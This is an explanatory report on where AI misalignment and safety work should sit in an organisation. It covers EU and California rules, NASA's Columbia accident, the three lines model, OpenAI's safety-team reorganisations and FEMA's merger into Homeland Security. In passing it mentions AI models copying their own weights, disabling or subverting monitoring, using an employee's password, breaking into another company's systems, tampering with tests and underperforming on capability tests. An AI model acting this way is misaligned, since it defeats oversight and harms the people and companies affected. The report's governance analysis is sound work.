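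The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The developer has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A model copying out its own weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the security team would probably handle the report even though the cause was misalignment.

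An ISO certificate covers only part of what the code requires. Signatories can use international standards, but only where a standard deals with the same requirements. ISO 42001 would help a developer show that it has assigned roles and kept records, but it does not define risk tiers for loss of control.

The AI Act more readily allows merged systems for high-risk uses, such as AI in some medical devices. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, but a provider that already needs one under another EU law, as a medical device maker does, may add the AI requirements to it instead of running a second system. The EU has postponed these high-risk duties until at least December 2027. They are a poor precedent for frontier developers because they concern products with a defined purpose, for which a quality department already knows roughly what a failure looks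 like.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Legislators list "loss of control" among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, along with hacking and biological attacks, in the law's opening findings (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

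California's frontier AI law works mainly through disclosure. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary, large developers must publish a framework describing their risk thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments, governance and protection of model weights. Before releasing a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that these summaries can be part of the document that usually accompanies a new model.

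California lets developers set their own thresholds, but AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* points out that they may not lie about whether they are complying with their own frameworks. If the invented developer were large enough for the law to apply, and had published a rule to delay any model that disabled its monitoring in tests, it would break the law by releasing such a model and claiming to have followed the framework. A vaguer framework would restrict it less, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague thresholds. Every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These assessments cover unreleased models, which an ISO certificate for a customer chatbot could leave out.

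The duty to report incidents is narrower. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a critical safety incident includes loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and unauthorised access to model weights with the same result. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer would probably not have to report the agent that logged in with an employee's password, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. A company that recorded only the incidents California requires it to report would miss many lesser ones that could warn it of worse.

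### Whether the law secures a minimum

The three sets of rules differ most clearly on the five signs of neglect.

| Sign of neglect | ISO 42001 | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No named owner | Roles for AI in general | Responsibilities for systemic risks at every level | Developer publishes its governance practices |
| No tests | Organisation decides what to test for | Must evaluate loss of control before release | Developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments |
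| No budget | Resources for AI in general | Suitable staff, money and computing power | No specific rule |
| No threshold | Organisation sets its own criteria | Measurable tiers for loss of control | Developer publishes its own thresholds |
| No power to stop a release | No specific rule | No release while the risk is unacceptable | No general duty to stop |

Supporters of a compliance-led approach can argue that legal rules secure a minimum that a voluntary specialist team cannot. A chief executive can overrule a voluntary team before a launch or close it to save money, but cannot waive the company's duties under the AI Act. Legal duties also apply to competitors, so a company that pays for tests is less likely to fall behind them. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which gives staff some recourse if managers ignore a bad test result.

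This argument is strong for the few developers that the EU code was written for, but much weaker for a company whose compliance programme consists of ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, because it can pass its audits without testing for misalignment. Most deployers are in that position. Neither the EU code's duties on systemic risk nor SB 53 applies to them, so their protection against misaligned agents depends largely on what they choose to include in their risk assessments and their contracts with developers.

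Even a strict law needs specialists to carry it out. The EU code calls for model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and a compliance department cannot design those by reading the code or easily tell when a test is out of date. Companies can also come to treat a legal minimum as a target. If five of the invented developer's 12 safety specialists could produce everything the AI Office asks for, a manager short of security staff would have a respectable reason to move the other seven to security work. Their search for kinds of misbehaviour that no rule yet mentions would be cut first.

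## Reporting lines and the power to stop work

Whether a manager can quietly move safety specialists to other work depends a good deal on who they report to. A reporting line is the chain of managers between an employee and the board. It affects how an organization handles a specialist risk because it influences the specialists' funding, careers and access to information, and determines who bad news passes through.

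Suppose the 12 safety specialists at the invented developer report to the head of model training. They need her approval for the computing time to run a test that might delay her own model. She writes their performance reviews, so someone who has held up two releases may wait longer for promotion. She may forget to tell them about a change in training until it is finished. When a test goes badly, she hears first and decides how to describe it to the chief executive. This can matter even if she is honest, because she may believe the result is a quirk of the test.

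Each extra manager in the reporting chain is another chance for a warning to be weakened. For example, if three managers stand between a specialist and the board, and each passes on a serious warning intact 80% of the time, about 51% of those warnings will reach the board intact. If the head of AI safety can also write to the board directly, and does so for 80% of warnings, about 90% will reach it, provided the two routes fail independently. In practice they may fail together because everyone involved has come to believe the same reassurances.

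### Safety staff at NASA before the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

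NASA had safety staff at its headquarters and at each of its space flight centres, but those who supported the shuttle depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding. The programme's budget affected how much safety work it could buy from a centre's safety office. The investigators objected that the programme was funding the people who oversaw it. They also found that careers in safety had lost prestige. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process, and was expected to give an independent assessment of his own activities before each launch.

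During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, and shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have shown it. The investigators thought managers should instead have had to show that the flight was safe. Engineers' emails about their concerns never reached the team managing the mission. That team discussed the damage assessment for about three minutes, although the earlier briefing on it had taken 40 minutes. The safety staff at these meetings were largely silent.

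NASA had received this criticism before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency and enough staff of its own. NASA created a headquarters office within weeks, but its head did not get direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on other programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. Reviewers in 1999 and 2002 raised the same problem. For 17 years, then, NASA had a safety office that was independent on its organisation chart, but the programme still paid for most of the oversight it received.

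Some of the weakening also came from integration with ordinary industrial practice. The human space flight programme cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half to align its inspections with the ISO 9000 and 9001 quality standards.

Moving safety further away from the shuttle programme would not have been enough to fix NASA's problems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that system safety engineering was already separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence the shuttle's design. Safety staff often had to choose between approving the programme's analysis and arguing against people who had more information and better tools. They depended on the programme for money, but were too far from the engineering to challenge it on technical grounds.

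### Authority over technical requirements

The investigators' main remedy was an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

It would also be the only body able to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly a shuttle that does not meet a requirement. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Of the 4,222 items on NASA's critical items list whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

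An AI developer grants waivers too, although it may not call them that. If the invented developer requires monitoring for every agent that can reach the internet, a team with a deadline may ask to run one experiment without it. If the team's own manager can approve the request, the requirement holds only as long as that manager is willing to refuse.

The investigators based their recommendation on organisations that they thought handled danger well. One was Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Its director serves at least eight years, and it encourages staff to air minority opinions. Another was SUBSAFE, which the Navy created after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE's programme managers cannot change a safety requirement without approval from both the people who own it and the people who verify compliance.

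Naval Reactors had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That is far more data than anyone has on frontier AI developers. If accidents had averaged one per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.4%, so the true rate was almost certainly lower. But the record cannot show how much the reporting line contributed, because Naval Reactors also had unusually thorough training, design and discipline.

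The investigators' other example has the same difficulty. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, independently checks rockets for the US Air Force and sends a formal letter when one is ready to launch. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The investigators credited the independent checks with greatly reducing engineering errors, but the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and payloads.

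Naval Reactors is a poor argument for putting safety in its own department, because its engineers are themselves responsible for safety. The investigators noted approvingly that it did not leave safety to a separate oversight body. It does separate technical decisions from the managers who must meet a budget and a schedule. NASA followed a similar principle when it placed its new technical authority in the chief engineer's office. In a report carried by SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed the changes felt that NASA had met the intent of the recommendations on management, because the shuttle programme no longer directly controlled technical requirements.

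### Hopkins's case for central control

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, has made the most general argument for independent reporting lines. In *Organising for Safety*, he argues that an organisation's culture comes largely from its structure, so the campaigns and workshops many companies use to change attitudes seldom improve safety. Where local business units have a lot of autonomy, profit and production tend to take precedence over safety, while central control of risk encourages higher standards.

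Hopkins developed part of this argument from the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City. Balu's thesis on the subject summarises his account: warnings there passed up through managers with commercial priorities, who could discount them. Independent reporting lines for safety specialists would let warnings bypass those managers. In an interview with Safety Solutions, Hopkins called for a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to impose a way of working. He added that companies like the idea of safety culture partly because it doesn't require them to change their structure.

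One objection to the central control that *Organising for Safety* proposes is that specialists at headquarters lose touch with the plant. They may miss a strange noise that a local engineer would recognise, and local staff may stop telling them things. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, the second part of a two-part paper that Hopkins co-wrote, deals with this problem more directly. It proposes that safety experts work at the operating units but answer to senior specialists in an independent line. At an AI developer, a safety specialist could sit with the training team every day while the head of AI safety decides her pay, promotion and budget.

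This seems a good answer to the problem of distance, but it has drawbacks. The specialist has two sets of loyalties, and colleagues who see her as an informer may leave her out of conversations. Operating managers may also decide that safety is no longer their job, which would be a serious loss because they make most of the daily decisions that affect it.

A more basic weakness is that Hopkins works largely from disasters and case studies, and the two-part paper draws on three situations at one oil and gas company. Estimating how much decentralisation raises the risk would also require knowing how many decentralised companies avoided disaster. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a company whose leaders already care about safety is more likely to give specialists a strong position. At Texas City, executives had already received plenty of warnings. An independent reporting line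 would have brought them more, but it would have prevented the explosion only if the specialists could also have stopped the unit or obtained money for repairs.

### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often describe these relationships with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. Operating teams, the first line, manage the risks their own work creates. Risk and compliance functions, the second line, set rules, give expert advice and challenge the operating teams. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board, so that managers cannot easily suppress its findings.

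Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has applied the model to AI developers. The invented developer could divide its misalignment work as follows.

| Line | Who | Work on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| First | Model training and product teams | Train models to behave well, restrict and monitor agents |
| Second | AI safety specialists | Set thresholds, design tests, object to a release |
| Third | Internal audit | Check that tests took place and that someone resolved the objections |

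Dividing work into lines is useful here because "AI safety" covers more than one of them. A researcher who changes the training process to make a model more honest does first-line work and needs to be close to the people training it. If she then judges whether the model is honest enough to release, she is checking her own work, as the division chief at NASA did. Twelve specialists may be too few to divide completely, but the developer can at least ensure that nobody signs off on a model they helped train.

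Security departments also combine these roles, since the chief information security officer usually runs defences, such as firewalls and access systems, and sets the rules that others must follow. Putting AI safety in that department separates it from model training but not from the department's own controls on AI agents, so someone else would need to check those controls.

Having three lines does not guarantee three independent checks. If internal auditors do not understand misalignment, they will ask the safety specialists whether the tests were good, and the third line will repeat the second's judgment. Operating teams may also take more risks because they expect someone later to catch their mistakes.

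### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. In 2023 it set up a separate team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to the team and hoped it would succeed within four years.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. In a statement reported by Daily Maverick (2024), Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. So the team had to compete for resources it had been publicly promised, even though it was separate and had famous leaders.

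The wording of the pledge also left room for disagreement. A share of existing resources is a fixed amount, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the total as the company grows. If a developer with 100 units of computing power promises 20 of them and later expands to 400, those 20 units are only 5% of the total. The company could say it had kept its promise, while researchers who remembered the 20% figure would feel cheated. A safety budget meant to grow with the company should specify a share of future resources and name someone who can enforce it.

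Fortune (2024) reported that after the two leaders left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into broader research. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in April, estimated in comments to Fortune (2024) that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit.

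In 2026 OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team, and the team's seven employees moved to other teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team's purpose was to promote the company's mission of benefiting humanity, although Gizmodo described it as a successor to Superalignment. Given that purpose, the closure is weak evidence about how much OpenAI tests for misalignment.

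The larger change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, which cited Wired. Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, a new position. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement.

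Closing a team does not necessarily end its work. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who leads a safety panel at OpenAI, said that other teams there had continued some of the dissolved teams' research and that about 200 people worked on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. His figure is not comparable with Kokotajlo's count of 30, because it included people who build guardrails, write model policy and carry out investigations, while Kokotajlo counted only those working on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

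### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling the technology site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

Both accounts agree on much of the arrangement, as Constantin (2026) sets out in an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Different senior staff are responsible for different subjects, including biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom it now calls its head of safety.

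The disagreement is about whether these people still form a team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August. Engadget corrected its own story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Several outlets had repeated the original claim, so their headlines are not further evidence for it.

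Whether someone has the time and duty to consider the subjects together matters more for governance than the name of the team. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's contractor analysed hazards in each of the shuttle's subsystems, but nobody in the programme was responsible for assessing the shuttle as a whole. Jain could make this kind of combined assessment at OpenAI, since the subject leaders report to her, but she is also responsible for other safety work. Scandinaro's former post would have been the obvious place for this task.

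OpenAI's statement doesn't cover misalignment, which the company has a separate alignment team to handle. The omission makes it harder to tell where the cybersecurity leader's responsibilities end and that team's begin. When a model breaks into another company's systems without instructions, as happened at Hugging Face, both have good reason to take the case, but each might reasonably expect the other to do so.

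### Influence on training, and who judges the result

OpenAI's July reorganisation merged safety into research rather than security, so it differs from the arrangement most companies are considering. The company's argument for it still deserves serious consideration. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, chief research officer Mark Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Gizmodo reported that he also said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

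Misalignment arises during training, so early influence is especially valuable. If a team rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing a working program. A safety specialist who sees the plan beforehand can suggest a better reward. One who first sees the finished model can only recommend releasing it, restricting it or retraining it, and retraining may take months. NASA's detached safety engineers had little influence on the shuttle's design for much the same reason.

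The case against embedding is that the people who judge safety will answer to someone with release targets. A vice president responsible for both research and safety has to weigh a more capable model against a safer one, and progress in capability is much easier to show. If she decides to release a model despite a worrying test result, there is no separate head of safety at her level to object. Staff who disagree must appeal to her superiors while she controls their careers.

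Allocating computing power is one example of the conflict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A vice president in charge of both could approve that allocation without weeks of negotiation between departments, but could also reduce it without any negotiation.

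In CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the changes to preparedness work much as Chen did, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Critics can point to the steady loss of senior safety staff. Besides Heidecke, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. But commercial executives were also leaving as the company prepared to go public, and people leave for many reasons. Gizmodo notes that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI reorganised to cut safety procedures and release products faster.

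Frequent changes of the head of safety are disruptive whatever the motive, because each new head needs time to learn which test results are normal and which managers will listen to her. Naval Reactors limits this turnover by giving its director a term of at least eight years.

A combined vice president of research and safety also could not be the independent executive that the European code of practice favours, so OpenAI would need to assign that role to someone else. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had earlier put safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Such a committee could provide some independence if its members do not all report to the person whose models they review.

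### Stopping a release and stopping a training run

OpenAI also has a check outside its management. Kolter's four-member panel can halt the release of a new AI system it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Formally, this is a stronger power than NASA's safety staff ever had. The panel can use this power only if its members hear about a problem in time, and most of what they know must come from employees. If those employees all report through one vice president, the panel needs its own way of reaching them.

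The power to stop a release also comes too late to prevent some harms. A model can attack another company while its developer is still training or testing it, so someone needs the authority to stop training and testing too.

In August 2026 OpenAI described a rule for pausing work when its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof where the Columbia investigators wanted it, because uncertainty is enough reason to pause and an engineer does not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

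The rule doesn't specify who decides if the safety team wants to pause but the research team is satisfied that the alarm was false. It also depends on a security boundary, so it would not apply to a model that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence that its safeguards worked. This happened after the July merger, which is evidence that an embedded safety function can slow research down. However, the pause followed a public break-in and early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities, and almost any structure would produce a pause in those circumstances. It would be more informative to know how often safety staff had stopped a run because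 of a worrying test, before any outsider had noticed a problem.

A developer can keep its own record of every request to stop a test, training run or release, noting who asked, who decided, how long the decision took and what happened next. If the record is empty after a year, staff probably don't believe they have the power to stop work, though it's possible that the models behaved perfectly. To help find out which is true, the head of AI safety could run an unannounced drill, asking for a halt and seeing whether the training team complies or looks for someone to overrule her.

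### Who owns AI risk in companies that deploy it

Most companies that use AI have no research department to merge safety into, so they usually choose between the chief information security officer, a legal or compliance department, the executive in charge of technology, and a committee with members from each. The World Economic Forum's *In the AI era, business governance means safeguarding trust*, a 2025 opinion article, reports without giving figures that more organisations are considering where AI governance should sit and that a few have given it to the security chief.

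The article's case for the security chief is that this executive has some independence from daily operations and already answers for several kinds of risk. Security departments also know how to do many of the things trustworthy AI needs, including setting policy, assessing risk and testing systems by attacking them. The article goes further and proposes putting one senior manager in charge of AI, security and data risk, with a line to the board and independence from the people delivering projects.

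A company can't manage AI agents it doesn't know about, and according to the article, many companies have incomplete or unreliable inventories of their technology. The security department is often the only one with a reason to find every system on the network, including AI tools that employees have started using without asking.

But the security chief's reporting line can undo these advantages. Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant to summarise patients' records, and its security chief reports to the head of technology, who has promised the board that the assistant will save money. The security chief discovers that the assistant can open records from every ward and wants to restrict it before launch. Her manager controls her budget and will look bad if the project is late. She is independent of the doctors and nurses, but not of the person with the strongest interest in a quick launch.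 The World Economic Forum article makes the general point that the security chief's place in the hierarchy affects both influence and perceived independence.

The hospital could fix this by letting her report to the chief executive or take disputes directly to a board committee. It would still need a senior doctor to judge whether the summaries are medically sound. Leaving out a patient's allergy breaks no security rule, and a security chief might not recognise the omission as dangerous. The doctor, like the security chief, therefore needs the power to switch the assistant off.

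Timing matters in these companies for the same reason as in AI research. According to the article, security staff often check a project only at the last minute, when it is finished, which is expensive and slows everyone down. If the hospital's security chief and a senior doctor join the project before the hospital signs the contract, they can require the supplier to limit what the assistant can read, log what it does and report any misbehaviour other customers have seen. After the hospital has signed, they may only be able to accept the assistant as it is or refuse to use it.

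## Safety bodies placed inside security organisations

Government mergers are the nearest thing to a test of what happens to a safety body inside a security organisation, because legislators investigate them and publish budgets, staff numbers and internal memos. The best-documented case is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the US government's disaster response. In 2003 it joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created by combining 22 agencies after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Two years later FEMA responded badly to Hurricane Katrina, and Congress investigated whether the merger was to blame.

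### FEMA inside Homeland Security

FEMA had been independent since 1979, but independence did not guarantee good work. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, outside reviewers called it "a patient in triage". It recovered later in the 1990s under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager, while still independent. The Bush administration had reportedly started to refocus the agency on civil defence and counterterrorism in spring 2001, before the merger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* (2007).

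The law that created the department kept FEMA's duty to handle every kind of disaster, but the agency became less able to do so. A Senate committee described the decline in *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)* (2006), a chapter of its report on Katrina. FEMA's national response teams, which go to the worst disasters, shrank from between 125 and 175 members after the 2001 attacks to about 25. Money for their exercises ran out in 2004, and that June the officials who lead FEMA's work at disaster sites warned its director, Michael Brown, that the teams had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment". Nothing changed, and the team sent to New Orleans 14 months later had never trained together.

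The agency was also short of staff. A House committee found in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 posts were vacant when Katrina struck. Acting directors ran eight of its ten regions, and the heads of preparedness, response and recovery had all left since 2003. Some of the departures were ordinary retirements, but FEMA also came second to last in a 2005 ranking of job satisfaction at government agencies.

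How much money FEMA lost is disputed. Brown told the Senate committee that the department had taken $77.9 million over three years, or 14.8% of the agency's discretionary budget. The department's chief financial officer conceded only $25 million. They disagreed partly over what counts as a cut. In 2004, for example, $28 million left FEMA along with preparedness work that another office had taken over. But the department's own figures for that year also include a general reduction of $34 million to pay for departmental management, which alone is more than its financial officer conceded. The department also turned down FEMA's requests for $100 million for catastrophe planning in 2004 and another $100 million for a housing plan and response teams in 2005.

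In January 2004 the Department of Homeland Security moved many of FEMA's preparedness grants to an office with a background in law enforcement. FEMA had used those grants to take part in the states' planning and exercises. Alabama's emergency director testified that without them, his state saw FEMA staff only when there was a disaster. In July 2005 the department decided to remove FEMA's remaining preparedness work too, but this took effect in October, too late to affect the response to Katrina.

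The grants also favoured preparing for terrorism over other disasters. Alabama took part in about 50 exercises a year, and its officials said nearly all of them had to involve a terrorist threat because of funding rules. New Orleans asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues but could not get approval. The bias was probably smaller than these examples suggest. Government auditors found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted local responders to have were useful in both terrorist attacks and other disasters. Responders learn much the same lessons from an evacuation drill for a bombing as from one for a storm.

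### What the inquiries blamed

Neither inquiry blamed FEMA's move into the department. The House committee concluded that the separation of preparedness from FEMA, the loss of experienced staff and the state of the response teams had made a poor performance in a disaster of this size "all but inevitable". The Senate committee called the separation a mistake, but found no evidence that placing FEMA in the department was a problem. It thought the department's larger staff and other assets could help in a disaster. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Senate Panel Advises Scrapping, Then Rebuilding, FEMA* (2006) reported the committee's most dramatic recommendation, to abolish the agency and start again. The committee still wanted FEMA's functions to stay within the department.

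One rival explanation is poor leadership. Brown and most of his senior aides had little or no experience of emergency management before they joined FEMA. David Walker, who headed the government's audit office, told the Senate committee that the quality of FEMA's leaders and whether it had enough resources would probably matter more than its place in the government. He pointed out that the Coast Guard was in the same department. It performed far better in New Orleans, rescuing nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded there.

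Six members of the Senate committee, including Lieberman and Levin, put more of the blame on the White House. They wrote in *Additional Views* that it had known long before the storm that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe. Another explanation is the size of the storm. The House committee found that FEMA's response was in some respects greater than ever before, and that the agency might have coped with a lesser disaster.

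These explanations are compatible with dilution. The storm's size explains why even a well-prepared FEMA would have struggled, but not why its response teams had shrunk. Better leaders might have won more money, but they would have had to get it from a department whose first concern was terrorism. Nobody can show how an independent FEMA would have fared in the same years. The whole government was prioritising terrorism, so a separate agency might have lost money too.

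### The protections of 2006

In 2006 the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but limited the department's power to change it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act gave most of the preparedness work back to FEMA. It also made FEMA a distinct entity within the department, like the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, and exempted it from the secretary's general power to reorganise the department. The secretary may not substantially reduce FEMA's authorities, functions or capability, or transfer most of its assets elsewhere. FEMA's head may make recommendations directly to Congress after informing the secretary.

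The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) told Congress that the Act had strengthened FEMA's position and helped it improve preparedness and response. In a report on whether FEMA should leave the department, the office warned that removal would cause "considerable upheaval" for both FEMA and the department (Government Executive, *Moving FEMA out of Homeland Security could pose risks*, 2009). An organisation that regrets a merger therefore has to weigh the disruption of undoing it against the benefits of separation.

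More recent events are less encouraging. House Transportation Committee Democrats investigated the department's diversion of FEMA resources to large-scale immigration enforcement and its effects on disaster readiness. Their report is partisan, but it describes the kind of transfer that the 2006 Act was supposed to limit. *FEMA Workforce*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examines reductions in FEMA's staff. It recommends that Congress consider requiring FEMA to base major staffing decisions on workforce planning and to report the results before each hurricane season. Without such planning, a rule that protects an agency's functions is hard to enforce because nobody knows how many people those functions need.

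### What happened to the department's older duties

Besides guarding ports and rescuing people, as it did successfully in New Orleans, the Coast Guard prevents oil spills, protects fisheries and inspects ships. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) calls such non-security duties "legacy mandates" and argues that the creation of the Department of Homeland Security weakened them. The president moved many agencies into the department and gave them new security duties without promising additional budgets, so they had to take the resources from their older work.

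This effect can be strong. In the two years before the 2001 attacks, 62% of the Coast Guard's operating hours went to work unrelated to homeland security. If security work had then doubled while total hours stayed the same, the time left for everything else would have fallen from 62 to 24 out of every 100 hours, a drop of 61%, even if nobody had decided to cut pollution control or fisheries patrols.

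*Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) reports that in the year to March 2003, hours spent protecting marine life fell by a third, hours on marine safety by 43% and hours on environmental protection by 64%. It also reports that annual spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. Across the whole department, the share of resources going to non-security work fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006.

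The timing complicates the argument. The Coast Guard joined the department only in early 2003, so the steepest falls in hours came before the merger, when the agency was already taking on new security work such as escorting ships into port. Cuéllar acknowledges this and argues that the merger made the new priorities permanent. That is plausible, since spending stayed low, but the Coast Guard later reported slight increases in some of its non-security hours.

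He also doubts the Coast Guard's claims that it met some of its non-security targets. It measured its protection of fisheries by the percentage of fishermen obeying the rules, but counted only those on vessels it boarded. If it boarded fewer vessels, the figure could improve while illegal fishing increased.

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast also claim, more controversially, that the White House supported such a large department partly because it wanted to weaken these older duties. As evidence, they cite the White House's insistence that the merger cost no extra money and its willingness to consider including agencies as remote from the task as the aviation regulator. They leave it to historians to decide how far the president and his advisers deliberately planned this, but their earlier claim about resources doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

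This kind of dilution can also happen without a merger. Cuéllar gives the example of the federal firearms bureau, which took on more criminal investigations while its number of inspectors stayed nearly flat. It inspected 54.7% of licensed gun dealers in 1969 and 4.8% in 1998.

### Agencies with several goals

In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) offers a general theory of such cases by applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about hard-to-measure work to government agencies. He predicts that an agency will do too little towards a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with its main goal, even if its officials are hardworking and loyal.

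An agency could in theory solve the problem by inventing better measures for the neglected goal. Biber thinks it often won't, because its history and its staff's training make the main goal seem like the real job. His main example is the US Forest Service, which was slow to develop information on wildlife because its professional culture centred on timber. A security department may similarly be slow to invent good tests for misalignment if its staff were trained to catch intruders.

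He describes five remedies, and each has an equivalent at an AI developer.

| Remedy | Government example | Equivalent at an AI developer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take back the decision | Congress alone has designated wilderness areas since 1964 | The board decides on risky releases | The board has little time |
| Split the agency | A new commission took over nuclear safety from the Atomic Energy Commission | A separate AI safety department | Someone must coordinate the two |
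| Change the culture | Agencies must study environmental effects before major projects | Staff assess misalignment before each release | The study can become a formality |
| Have another body comment | Wildlife agencies advise on licences for hydroelectric dams | Outside experts review the tests | The developer can ignore them |
| Let another body block decisions | The wildlife service enforces limits on harm to endangered species | A regulator or independent panel can stop a release | Delay and legal disputes |

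Economists and political scientists most often propose splitting up an agency with conflicting goals, but Biber expects this to be of limited use. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would constantly interfere with one another. The government would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would have to balance the same conflicting goals. AI safety and security partly overlap in a similar way, since both need to control what an AI agent can access.

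The attempt to change agencies' culture has the longest record. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. The law's most important effect may have been that agencies full of engineers had to hire biologists. Sometimes the biologists gradually changed how people at the agency thought. In other cases managers put them in a unit with little influence, or began the study after committing to the project. Biber finds that the law worked best when courts, Congress or the public put pressure on the agency. A developer that adds a misalignment assessment to its release procedure should expect similar results. The assessment is likely to matter more if someone outside the project can reject it.

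Two other works test parts of this reasoning. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those balancing more programmes performed worse. This seems to be mainly because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same people, as when an agency both promotes and polices an industry. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a mathematical model to show that combining competing missions can still be better than separating them, because the underlying tasks may need coordination.

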